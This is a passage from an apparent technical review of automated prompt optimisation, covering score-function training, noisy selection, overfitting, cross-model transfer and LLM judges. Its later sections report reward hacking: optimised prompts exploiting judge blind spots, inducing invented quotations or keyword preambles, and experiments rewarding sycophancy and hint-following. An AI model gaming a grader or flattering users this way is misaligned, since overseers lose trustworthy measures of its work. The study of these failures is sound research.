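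In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with Qwen3-4B. GEPA raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%, but accuracy on AIME 2025 barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.9%. *PrefPO* (2026) compared several optimisers on nine tasks. The paper's own method did best on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two.

Wahi also cites a study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive and GRPO's advantage depended on the task. He suggests that such disagreements could arise because methods differ in which behaviours they can produce, how efficiently they find them, or how much information their feedback contains. GEPA and GRPO differ in all three ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

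### Training a policy to write prompts

Instead of asking a fixed proposer for better prompts, we can train it to write them. Let π_θ(z) be the probability that a prompt-writing model with weights θ, the policy, writes prompt z. Training maximises the average of J over the policy's prompts:

F(θ) = Σ_z π_θ(z) J(z).

F never exceeds J at the best prompt, and equals it if the policy always writes a best prompt. Since J(z) doesn't depend on θ, the gradient of F is Σ_z J(z) ∇π_θ(z). Substituting ∇π_θ(z) = π_θ(z) ∇log π_θ(z) turns this sum into an average over prompts that the policy writes:

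∇F = E[J(z) ∇log π_θ(z)].

This still contains J, which we can't compute. But J(z) is the average of U(Y) over outputs Y from prompt z, and the other factor doesn't depend on Y. We can therefore replace J(z) with the score of a single output:

∇F = E[U(Y) ∇log π_θ(z)].

The program writes one prompt, runs the studied model once, and multiplies the output's score by the gradient of the prompt's log-probability. This product is an unbiased estimate of ∇F, called the score-function gradient. Computing it requires differentiating only the policy, so the studied model can be closed.

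We can also subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from U(Y) without introducing bias, because the average of ∇log π_θ(z) is zero. This average equals Σ_z ∇π_θ(z), which is the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. A good baseline reduces the variance.

The estimate is unbiased for J only if the examples behind each score are a fresh sample from the task. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) does not meet this condition. Its policy, a 9-billion-parameter model, writes a prompt after reading ten transcripts of the studied model's attempts, and is rewarded for accuracy on those same ten questions. A prompt that copied the correct answers from the transcripts could earn a high reward and be useless on other questions.

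The trained policy did well on new questions. It raised accuracy on the puzzle set Enigmata by 16.8 points to 51.6%, compared with a gain of 5.5 points before training. It beat GEPA on Enigmata and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems, but scored 46.6% on PlanBench to GEPA's 50.8%. On JustLogic, which Singhal and colleagues left out of the training, the policy scored at most 54.4%, compared with 65.5% for GEPA. Training took 12,800 prompts per benchmark, each scored on ten questions, so at least 128,000 runs. Once trained, the policy needs only ten transcripts to write a new prompt.

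In *GFlowPO* (2026), another trained prompt writer reached 95.3% on the Letters List task, compared with 77.0% for GEPA. GEPA was competitive early on, while the trained method was collecting its first 400 prompts.

### Why rare success defeats the gradient

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Suppose a policy writes prompt A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and prompt B otherwise. At θ = 0, each prompt has probability ½, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is ½ for A and −½ for B. If A succeeds at rate a and B at rate b, the true gradient is (a − b)/4. The estimate from one run is ½ after a success with A, −½ after a success with B, and 0 after any failure. The average square of this estimate is (a + b)/8.

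In both cases below, A is twice as good as B:

| | Success rates 0.6 and 0.3 | Success rates 0.0002 and 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.075 | 0.000025 |
| Standard deviation of a one-run estimate | 0.33 | 0.0061 |
| Runs needed for a standard error of half the gradient | 76 | 240,000 |

Using the average success rate as the baseline reduces 76 to 40 but barely changes the 240,000. With 1,000 runs at the lower rates, there is an 86% chance that every run fails and the estimate is exactly zero. If exactly one run succeeds, there is a one-in-three chance that it used B, the worse prompt, in which case the update makes the better prompt less likely. GRPO has the same difficulty, because it gets no learning signal from a group whose outputs all receive the same reward (*P^2O*, 2026).

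Noise can also swamp the gradient when success is common, if the prompts differ little. Gao and colleagues split the expected variance of the estimated scores into sampling noise and real differences. For N prompts with success rates pₙ on one question, and M outputs per prompt, it is

(N − 1)/N² · Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average rate. Take 16 prompts with two outputs each, and let the success rates be near 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise term is 0.116 and the real differences contribute 0.0025, so 98% of the variation between scores is luck.

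Adding questions reduces the noise, but it also reduces the real differences between prompts if different prompts help with different questions. On AIME, Gao and colleagues made no progress with reinforcement learning on all 30 training problems. When they trained on only the two problems where success varied most between prompts, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 47.0% to 54.0%. A second pair chosen in the same way gave 50.1%. Two problems estimate J poorly, but the policy was able to improve its score on them. On IFBench, where the same instructions tend to help with most questions, training on all 64 examples gave 39.5%, compared with 35.7% for training on four.

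### What the search learns from one run

Methods differ greatly in how much one run of the studied model tells them:

| Signal | What one run returns | Access needed | When success is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | One number | Outputs | Almost always zero |
| Target likelihood | One exact probability per target token, and a gradient if the weights are available | Token probabilities | Still distinguishes prompts |
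| Written feedback | A description of what went wrong | Outputs, and an evaluator that can explain its grade | Still describes each failure |

A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information per run, and only about 0.0015 bits when one run in 10,000 succeeds. The likelihood provides much more information, but about one chosen text rather than U.

A proposer can learn from written feedback which change to make. If a program fails because it calls a function that doesn't exist, the error message includes the function's name, while the score is only a 0. The proposer can turn that message into a rule after seeing it once. This would explain how GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score on four tasks with between 6 and 179 runs on the feedback set, although it used many more on the selection set.

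Feedback helps the proposer write a candidate, but GEPA still accepts or rejects the candidate by its score. If a rewrite raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a batch of ten runs will almost certainly contain no successes either before or after the rewrite, so GEPA will discard the improvement. Feedback helps with rare behaviours only when a single rewrite makes them common enough to appear in a small batch.

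### Objectives that nobody scored

Written feedback can also include advice about things that U doesn't measure. Suppose U is 1 for a correct answer and the feedback often includes complaints that answers are too long. The proposer will tend to add an instruction to be brief along with any useful rule. If the useful rule raises the score, the program accepts both. Brevity becomes a second objective that influences every proposal, and no one has decided how much accuracy or detail to give up for it.

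Small batches alone can let such instructions through. If an edit leaves the success rate at 0.5, ten outputs from the new prompt will have a higher average than ten from the old one 41% of the time. Testing on the larger selection set will remove an edit that clearly lowers U, but it can't detect a change in a property that U doesn't measure.

The request to the proposer can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues mention adding a line that asks for concise, generally applicable instructions, which they describe as informal regularisation. Gao and colleagues asked their policy for a prompt that makes the model "think and reason like a human", but their reward counted only correct answers. Their best prompt told the model to write like a person thinking aloud, including doubts and dead ends. We can't tell from the score whether the gain required that style.

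Singhal and colleagues print a prompt that their policy wrote during training on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It forbids the model to use "probably", "I think" or any other sign of uncertainty. The policy may have been responding to transcripts in which the model gave up and guessed. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a prompt like this could raise accuracy while making the model sound certain of its wrong answers. To detect that, a developer would have to measure expressed confidence separately from accuracy, under the old and new prompts.

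## Whether the gain carries over to new examples and other models

Even when U measures everything a developer cares about, a search maximises only its average over a sample of examples. The winning prompt's score is partly due to luck on that sample, so the gain usually shrinks on new examples. It may shrink further on a different model.

### Luck in the winning score

Suppose 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.70, and we test each on its own 50 random examples. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.065, and the highest score will average about 0.85. The highest score will average 0.80 with ten prompts and 50 examples each, and 0.75 with 100 prompts and 500 examples each.

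The inflated score causes no regret here, because all the prompts are equally good. Suppose instead that their true accuracies vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The winner will score about 0.87 but have a true accuracy of 0.73, while the best of the 100 prompts has a true accuracy of about 0.775. The regret is about 0.04, which is more than the real gain of 0.03.

In practice, a program usually tests all the prompts on the same examples. An easy sample raises every score, so luck affects the choice between prompts only when it differs between them. If every prompt has an accuracy of 0.70 and any two get different results on 10% of questions, their results have a correlation of 0.76, and the best score among 100 prompts will average 0.78 instead of 0.85.

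Repeated rounds make the inflation worse, because each round builds on the previous winner's luck. Suppose we write 50 prompts at once, all with a true accuracy of 0.70, and any two differ on 10% of questions. The best score on a shared sample of 50 questions will average about 0.77. If we write the prompts in five rounds of ten, and each new prompt differs from the last winner on a random 10% of questions, the final winner's score will average about 0.88, though its true accuracy is still 0.70. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports this pattern in a beam search, which keeps the best few prompts in each round. The search consistently found the best scores on its development examples, but the test scores levelled off.

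*SPLICE* (2026) presents another evolutionary prompt search and tests it on SST-5, the film-review task with five classes. The returned prompt scored 5.9 points higher than the starting prompt on the validation examples used to choose it (59.9% against 54.0%), but only 0.1 points higher on test examples (56.3% against 56.2%).

A held-out set gives an unbiased score for the returned prompt, because the search never used those examples. It doesn't improve the choice of prompt, since the search may already have discarded a better one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 correct answers out of 24 on the development examples but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out ones. If we picked the prompt with the higher held-out score, those 120 examples would become part of the search, and we would need new ones for an unbiased score.

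When a model samples its outputs, its score can also vary between runs on the same examples. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a search on HotpotQA in which the best candidate scored 4.2 points lower when it was validated a second time. In the same work, a prompt that had not been validated scored 52.0% on the test set, while the prompt with the highest validation score got 49.3%, a difference of four answers out of 150.

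### A bound from the probability of the prompt

We can limit the inflation without a held-out set if we assign a probability P(z) to every allowed prompt before seeing the examples. Suppose that U lies between 0 and 1 and that the n examples are independent. For any single prompt, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, says that J(z) falls more than t below Ĵ(z) with probability at most e^(−2nt²). We choose t separately for each prompt so that this probability equals δ × P(z). Since the P(z) add up to at most 1, the chance that any prompt exceeds its own limit is at most δ. With confidence 1 − δ, every prompt therefore satisfies

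Ĵ(z) − J(z) ≤ √((ln 1/P(z) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

The limit holds for all prompts at once, so it covers whichever one the search returns, however many rounds it takes. The quantity ln 1/P(z) is the prompt's description length in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows:

| Prompt | Description length | Largest shortfall on new examples |
|---|---|---|
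| 20 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 216 nats | 0.33 |
| Fluent text to which a language model gives a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ | 40 nats | 0.15 |
| A prompt fixed before seeing the examples | 0 nats | 0.04 |

The last row also applies to a held-out test, because the prompt the search returns is fixed before the test begins. Testing it on 70 held-out examples gives a limit of 0.15, the same limit that the fluent prompt gets from the 1,000 examples used in the search. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why short prompts overfit so little than for replacing a held-out test.

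Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used bounds of this kind for that purpose. They studied CLIP as an image classifier, which compares each picture with one text prompt per class. A greedy search built the prompts token by token from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408, always adding the token that most reduced the training error. For P(z), they used the probability that the language model LLaMA-7B assigns to the prompts. Their formula is slightly looser than the one above, with ln(n/δ) + 2 in place of ln(1/δ) and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. The table gives error rates for the larger CLIP model:

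| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Limit if all prompts are equally probable | Limit with LLaMA's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet (handwritten prompts) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The prompt search had little capacity to fit noise. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, whereas a neural network trained in the usual way can fit random labels. Longer prompts widened the gap between training and test accuracy, but only slightly for prompts of up to ten tokens.

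A tighter limit on the error doesn't mean a lower error. With 20 images per class, the search on CIFAR-10 had a training error of 2.0%, a test error of 13.8% and a limit of 63.4%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features had a test error of 3.8%, although its limit was above 100% and so guaranteed nothing. The limits also assume that CLIP was not trained on the images used in the search, which Akinwande and colleagues could not check because its training data are not public.

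*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such limits for small samples by using some of the data to choose P(z). Akinwande and colleagues cite an earlier argument that choosing P(z) this way works much like a held-out test, so it does less to explain why prompts generalise.

### Gains on the search examples and on new ones

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and depended largely on language-model judges. GEPA used 24 tasks for feedback and 24 for selection, and the test set had 500 tasks on other topics. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the selection tasks but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test tasks. Over three runs of GEPA, the average gain on the test tasks was 0.107.

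Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were answers copied from the feedback tasks, but these can't have raised the selection score because the selection tasks covered other topics. The copied answers earned no extra reward even on the questions they came from.

This is plausible. The confidence interval for the test gain implies that the change on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.065. The gain on the selection tasks exceeded the test gain by 0.123, or 1.9 standard errors. The luckiest of six independent rewrites would exceed its true gain by at least that much about one time in six. The 24 tasks also came from only 12 topics, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

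The description-length bound gives no useful limit for this agent. Its two optimised prompts together have about 3,600 words, and even at 2 nats per word, a limit of 0.15 would require about 160,000 examples. The gain seems to have carried over to new topics because much of the prompt text was general advice. Lumer and colleagues wrote their own version of the rules GEPA had found, and it reproduced most of the improvement.

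The gain shrank less on new examples in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which covers 17 searches that returned an edited prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the search examples and 5.2 on the test examples. Twelve of the prompts raised accuracy on the search examples. Nine of those also raised it on the test examples, and the other three each got one fewer test example right.

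*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which studies soft prompts for detecting objects in images, reports one of the largest drops in gain on new examples. For Gemma-4-12B, the search chose settings such as the learning rate by their results on part of a very small training set. Over eight datasets, the chosen settings beat the control by 11.0 points of mean average precision (mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100) on that data, but by only 0.8 points on test images. On three of the datasets, they scored below the control on the test images.

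| Study | Examples used for selection | Gain on those examples (points) | Gain on test examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPLICE* | Validation set of film reviews | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Lumer and colleagues | 24 research tasks | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* | Validation sets, average of 17 prompts | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* | Part of a very small training set, average of 8 datasets | 11.0 | 0.8 |

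Between 2% and 66% of the gain carried over. This range isn't typical, because the papers singled out some of these results as failures. The soft-prompt study, for instance, found that selecting on a small sample was much more reliable with another model, Qwen3-VL.

Selecting prompts by score can help even when the scores are very noisy. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared search scores with scores on 80 test examples for about a dozen prompts per task. Across 34 combinations of model and benchmark, the median rank correlation was only 0.20, but the chosen prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on new examples. A low correlation is partly expected, because the comparison mostly covered prompts with high search scores and test scores from 80 examples are also noisy.

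Testing on held-out examples from the same source also can't show whether a gain carries over to a different task. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, the best optimiser raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy on held-out puzzles from 26.3% to 33.9%. But in games against the chess engine Stockfish, the model's average loss per move fell only from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn, a change small enough to be noise.

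### Searching on one model and using the prompt on another

A developer may want to search for a prompt on model A and use it on model B, perhaps because A is cheaper or its gradients are available. The objective on A, J_A, is then a surrogate for the objective on B, J_B.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, moved prompts among eleven models: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The task was ANLI, where a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. They ran a short, 20-step GEPA search on each model, then tried the best prompt for each on the other ten, using 400 test examples. Most changes in accuracy were neutral or negative, and the average change was −1.4 percentage points. The results also depended on direction, so model A's prompt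 could help model B even if B's prompt did not help A.

On average, a model gave the same answer under another model's optimised prompt as under its original prompt on 90.4% of examples. If at most 9.6% of answers change, the change in accuracy on 400 examples has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so a loss of 1.4 points for one pair of models could be noise. The average over all 110 pairs is more reliable, although every pair used the same examples.

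Other studies have more positive results. In the chess study, transferring a prompt to another model raised accuracy in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. A prompt's gain on its original model was a poor guide to how well it would transfer. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. A prompt found for Jev, a much weaker model that picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy to 17.6%, compared with an average of 16.3% for the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose which prompts to transfer by their scores on the same 559 test puzzles.

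*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 and used on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. They usually beat the initial prompts, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a search shortened the worked examples in prompts while preserving their effect. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on the other five models, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of them.

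### Soft prompts and model updates

Each model looks up its own embeddings for the tokens of a hard prompt, but the vectors of a soft prompt may mean something quite different in another model's embedding space. If the two models' embeddings differ in size, the vectors won't work in the other model.

*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that soft prompts carried over extremely poorly even between models with embeddings of the same size. They carried over better between a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it, probably because the smaller model's embeddings had started as copies of the larger one's. Replacing the soft prompts' vectors with their nearest tokens first would not have helped, since on one BERT model the soft prompts recalled 48.3% of the facts in a test and their nearest tokens recalled only 1.2%.

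The gain from a soft prompt may partly carry over to a newer model in the same family. The object-detection study applied prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, to Qwen3.5-9B. Average mAP rose from 9.9 with no soft prompt to 10.7, compared with 14.7 on the original model. The prompts helped on 13 datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and hurt on seven, by an average of 3.1. The original model also turned each soft prompt into a written instruction, but the new model did better with the soft prompt on 18 of the 20 datasets. These are all single runs, and results in this setting vary by 20–28% between random seeds.

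Several methods translate the vectors instead of copying them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, projected soft prompts into another model's embedding space. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) translates prompts through a relative space, which describes each vector by its similarity to reference points that both models share, and reports better results from combining prompts from several source models. Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, translated prompts for an updated model without any task data or training on the new model. With their best settings, the translated prompt beat the baselines in 88.9% of cases, but the method missed most of the possible improvement.

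*Don't Start Over* (2026) trains one small network to convert many users' personal soft prompts for the new model, B. It trains this network to minimise the task loss on B, which avoids using J_A as a surrogate but requires labelled data and B's gradients.

Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. When Chlenski and colleagues measured how deleting each sentence of a question affected Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers, five repeated runs gave identical results, but their correlation with a run from about two months earlier was only 0.925. The measured gain from a prompt may therefore go out of date even if the developer using it changes nothing.

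### What the two models would have to share

The surrogate gap is now g(z) = J_A(z) − J_B(z). By the earlier bound, the regret on B is at most g(ẑ) − g(z*) plus the search's shortfall on A, where ẑ is the returned prompt and z* is the best prompt for B. The gap must therefore be about the same at both prompts. This means the same prompt changes have to help both models, even if the models differ in ability or give different answers. For instance, a formatting instruction helps only a model that makes the errors the instruction corrects.

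The coin-flip predictors from earlier show how a prompt can fail to carry over even when both models predict perfectly from their training. Suppose that A has seen only coins that land heads 20% or 70% of the time, B has seen coins of every bias equally often, and we want both to predict the 70% coin:

| Prompt | A's probability of heads | B's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 0.700 | 0.917 |
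| Seven heads and three tails | 0.699 | 0.667 |

A prompt search on model A returns ten heads, which is a poor prompt for model B. The natural prompt works well on both. Ten heads identify the 70% coin only if no coin has a stronger bias, so the optimised prompt depends on A's prior over tasks.

Chlenski and colleagues measured something close to the required similarity in language models. They gave all eleven models the same ten alternative prompts and recorded how far each prompt shifted a model's preference between the possible answers on every example. The average squared correlation between models was 0.48 for the preferences but only 0.09 for the shifts. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.84 and 0.10, so models that give very similar answers can still respond differently to the same change of prompt.

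The figures for hosted models need some caution because their services omitted between 13.5% and 51.0% of the answer scores needed on ANLI. Chlenski and colleagues replaced the missing scores with a low constant. Doing the same in a related measurement on another dataset reduced the median squared correlation between hosted models from 0.52 to 0.13. However, missing scores can't explain the whole result, since the Qwen models had no missing scores and their shifts still had an average squared correlation of only 0.03.

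A prompt can raise average accuracy on two models even if it helps them on different examples, so a low correlation between the per-example shifts doesn't rule out a shared gain. The direct test is to compare model B's accuracy with the starting prompt and with the returned prompt on the same held-out examples.

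## A judge or reward model as the surrogate

A held-out test measures J only if the scores on the new examples are correct. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether a reply encourages a delusion or whether a clinical note leaves out something important. People can often judge such things, but at three minutes per output, 50,000 outputs would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Experimenters therefore use either a judge, usually a language model with a written rubric, or a reward model trained on human comparisons. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that optimising against such a judge also means optimising against its blind spots.

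### Random error and systematic error

We can write the judge's score for an output y as U(y) + b(y) + noise. The noise varies each time the judge scores the same output and averages to zero, while b(y) is an error that the judge repeats every time. Averaging ten scores of y divides the variance of the noise by ten but leaves b(y) unchanged. With enough outputs and scores, the average score of a prompt z therefore approaches J(z) + g(z), where the surrogate gap g(z) is the average of b over the prompt's outputs. More samples help the search maximise J + g, but the prompt that maximises J + g may not maximise J.

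Random errors do little harm when samples are plentiful. Suppose a judge passes or fails each output and gets 5% of its verdicts wrong at random, regardless of the output. A prompt with success rate J then has an expected pass rate of 0.05 + 0.9J. This rises with J, so ranking prompts by expected pass rate gives the same order as ranking them by success rate.

Errors that depend on the content of the output are more dangerous, because a prompt can change the content. Suppose a model answers questions about documents, and its judge scores every answer correctly except for wrong answers backed by an invented quotation, which it always passes. Under the starting prompt, 5% of outputs are of this kind, so the judge is right on 95%. The search compares three prompts:

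| Prompt | Correct answers | Wrong, with an invented quotation | Wrong, without one | Judge's pass rate | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% | 5% | 35% | 65% | 5% |
| "Check each step" | 75% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| "Support every answer with a quotation" | 40% | 58% | 2% | 98% | 58% |

The search returns the quotation prompt, for a regret of 0.35. The judge is now wrong on most of that prompt's outputs, although the judge itself has not changed. Scoring each output 100 times would give the same verdicts, and testing the prompt on new documents with the same judge would again give a pass rate of about 98%. If the 5% of errors had been random, the expected pass rates would have been 59%, 72.5% and 41%, and the search would have returned the best prompt.

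### Validation on ordinary outputs

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its scores with human ones on a sample of outputs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this for *Bloom*, a tool that generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour, runs a model through them and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. While developing it, they read transcripts and repeatedly revised the judge's set-up to fix mistakes. They then labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which is useful because Bloom counts a behaviour as present when it scores 7 or higher. The few large disagreements showed no systematic pattern.

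This is reasonable evidence for Bloom's purpose, which is to measure how often a known behaviour appears, but much weaker evidence that a search could safely maximise the judge's score. Forty transcripts over 12 behaviours is only about three per behaviour. A judge error that affects 1% of ordinary transcripts has a 67% chance of not appearing in a sample of 40, yet a search may find a prompt for which most outputs trigger it.

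Gupta and colleagues also had judges score 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Repeated scoring measures the noise but not b(y), since a judge can make the same mistake all five times.

A correlation can also come mostly from comparisons that the search never makes, such as those between answers to different questions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but choosing the answer it scored highest for each question gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between questions, because every model answered some questions well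 and others poorly. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27, and about two thirds of the comparisons were ties.

In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of answers, asking the judge directly which answer was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. A prompt search that tests every candidate on the same questions also depends on differences between answers to the same question. Averaging over many questions makes ties less of a problem, but does not correct a consistent preference for the wrong kind of answer. Landesberg studied a single round of selection and did not cover repeated optimisation.

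### How true reward changes under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of continued optimisation against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers with this model and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

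The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), which is about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

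Larger proxies and more training comparisons improved gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Simple random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher proxy scores always raises the expected gold score. The gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), so the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score when the two variances are equal. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall requires either noise with a different distribution or another kind of error.

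The experiment has two limits for our purposes. First, the gold scores came from a model built in much the same way as the proxies, so the gold model and the proxies may share more errors with each other than with real people. Second, neither optimisation method changed the prompt.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train directly on preferences, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

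True reward doesn't always rise before it falls. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), cited by Wahi, analyse output selection and find four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by improvement. The pattern depends on which outputs the judge overrates, as in the earlier calculation with five outputs. For prompt search, the evidence only compares a few prompts, which can show that a judge's error was exploited but can't trace the whole curve of true reward.

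### Cases from a production system

The most detailed cases come from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, in which Wahi (2026) describes his own production system for rewriting prompts automatically. The system is used mostly to review legal and commercial documents. All the models came from one proprietary family, the pass rates came from single runs, and outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

In one group of tests, a model had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, quote the offending text and explain the problem. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms and had failed a sound explanation for lacking a standard phrase. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's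 precision in finding defects did not change.

Some of the explanations may have been sound before the change, in which case the original 23.1% was too low and part of the rise corrected that error. Even so, the judge's score rose by 57 points with no improvement in finding defects. The exact figures also need caution because the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases. Each suite had between 9 and 19 cases, and no single number in that range gives both percentages.

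Tuning a judge had the same problem as tuning a prompt on a small sample. For a separate task, scoring code from 1 to 5, Wahi adjusted a judge's instructions until its scores exactly matched human scores on 12 of 15 code directories (80%). With the same instructions, the judge matched 28 of all 54 directories (51.9%). Those 28 include the original 12, so it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). The reference scores for those 39 came from a model that Wahi had calibrated on the human scores, so some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes.

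Four successive revisions of the judge's rubric also failed to improve on the first version's 46.3% agreement over the 54 directories. Agreement reached 51.9% when the judge was asked to write its explanation before its score instead of after it, but that is a gain of only three directories over the first version, which is too small to be convincing from one run each.

A surrogate also includes the program that turns the judge's text into a number. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the program recorded each missing rating as a 3. Because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the broken prompt. In another case, a data-processing error marked contracts without required tax clauses as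 compliant, so the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt.

Wahi's best evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and because the same judge scored both sets, the comparison can't reveal errors the judge makes on both.

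### Does the prompt reveal the exploit?

A developer can read an optimised prompt but can't read a change to a model's weights in the same way. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested whether this makes exploits easier to spot. They ran GEPA in three environments with deliberately exploitable rewards:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
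- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show whether each user accepts AI advice uncritically, and the reward favours agreeing with the users who do.
- In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, such as "rock and roll" followed by "roll the dice", and then criticises its own chain. A language-model grader reads the criticism, so admitting that a link is weak can lower the reward.

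The first two environments directly reward the unwanted behaviour. Word Chain is closer to a typical judging problem, because the grader is supposed to assess the chain but the model's own assessment influences the grade.

Biddulph and Carroll compared models using GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning, matching them by how often they exploited the reward. They checked whether the optimised prompt described the exploit and whether the trained model mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. In all three environments, trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

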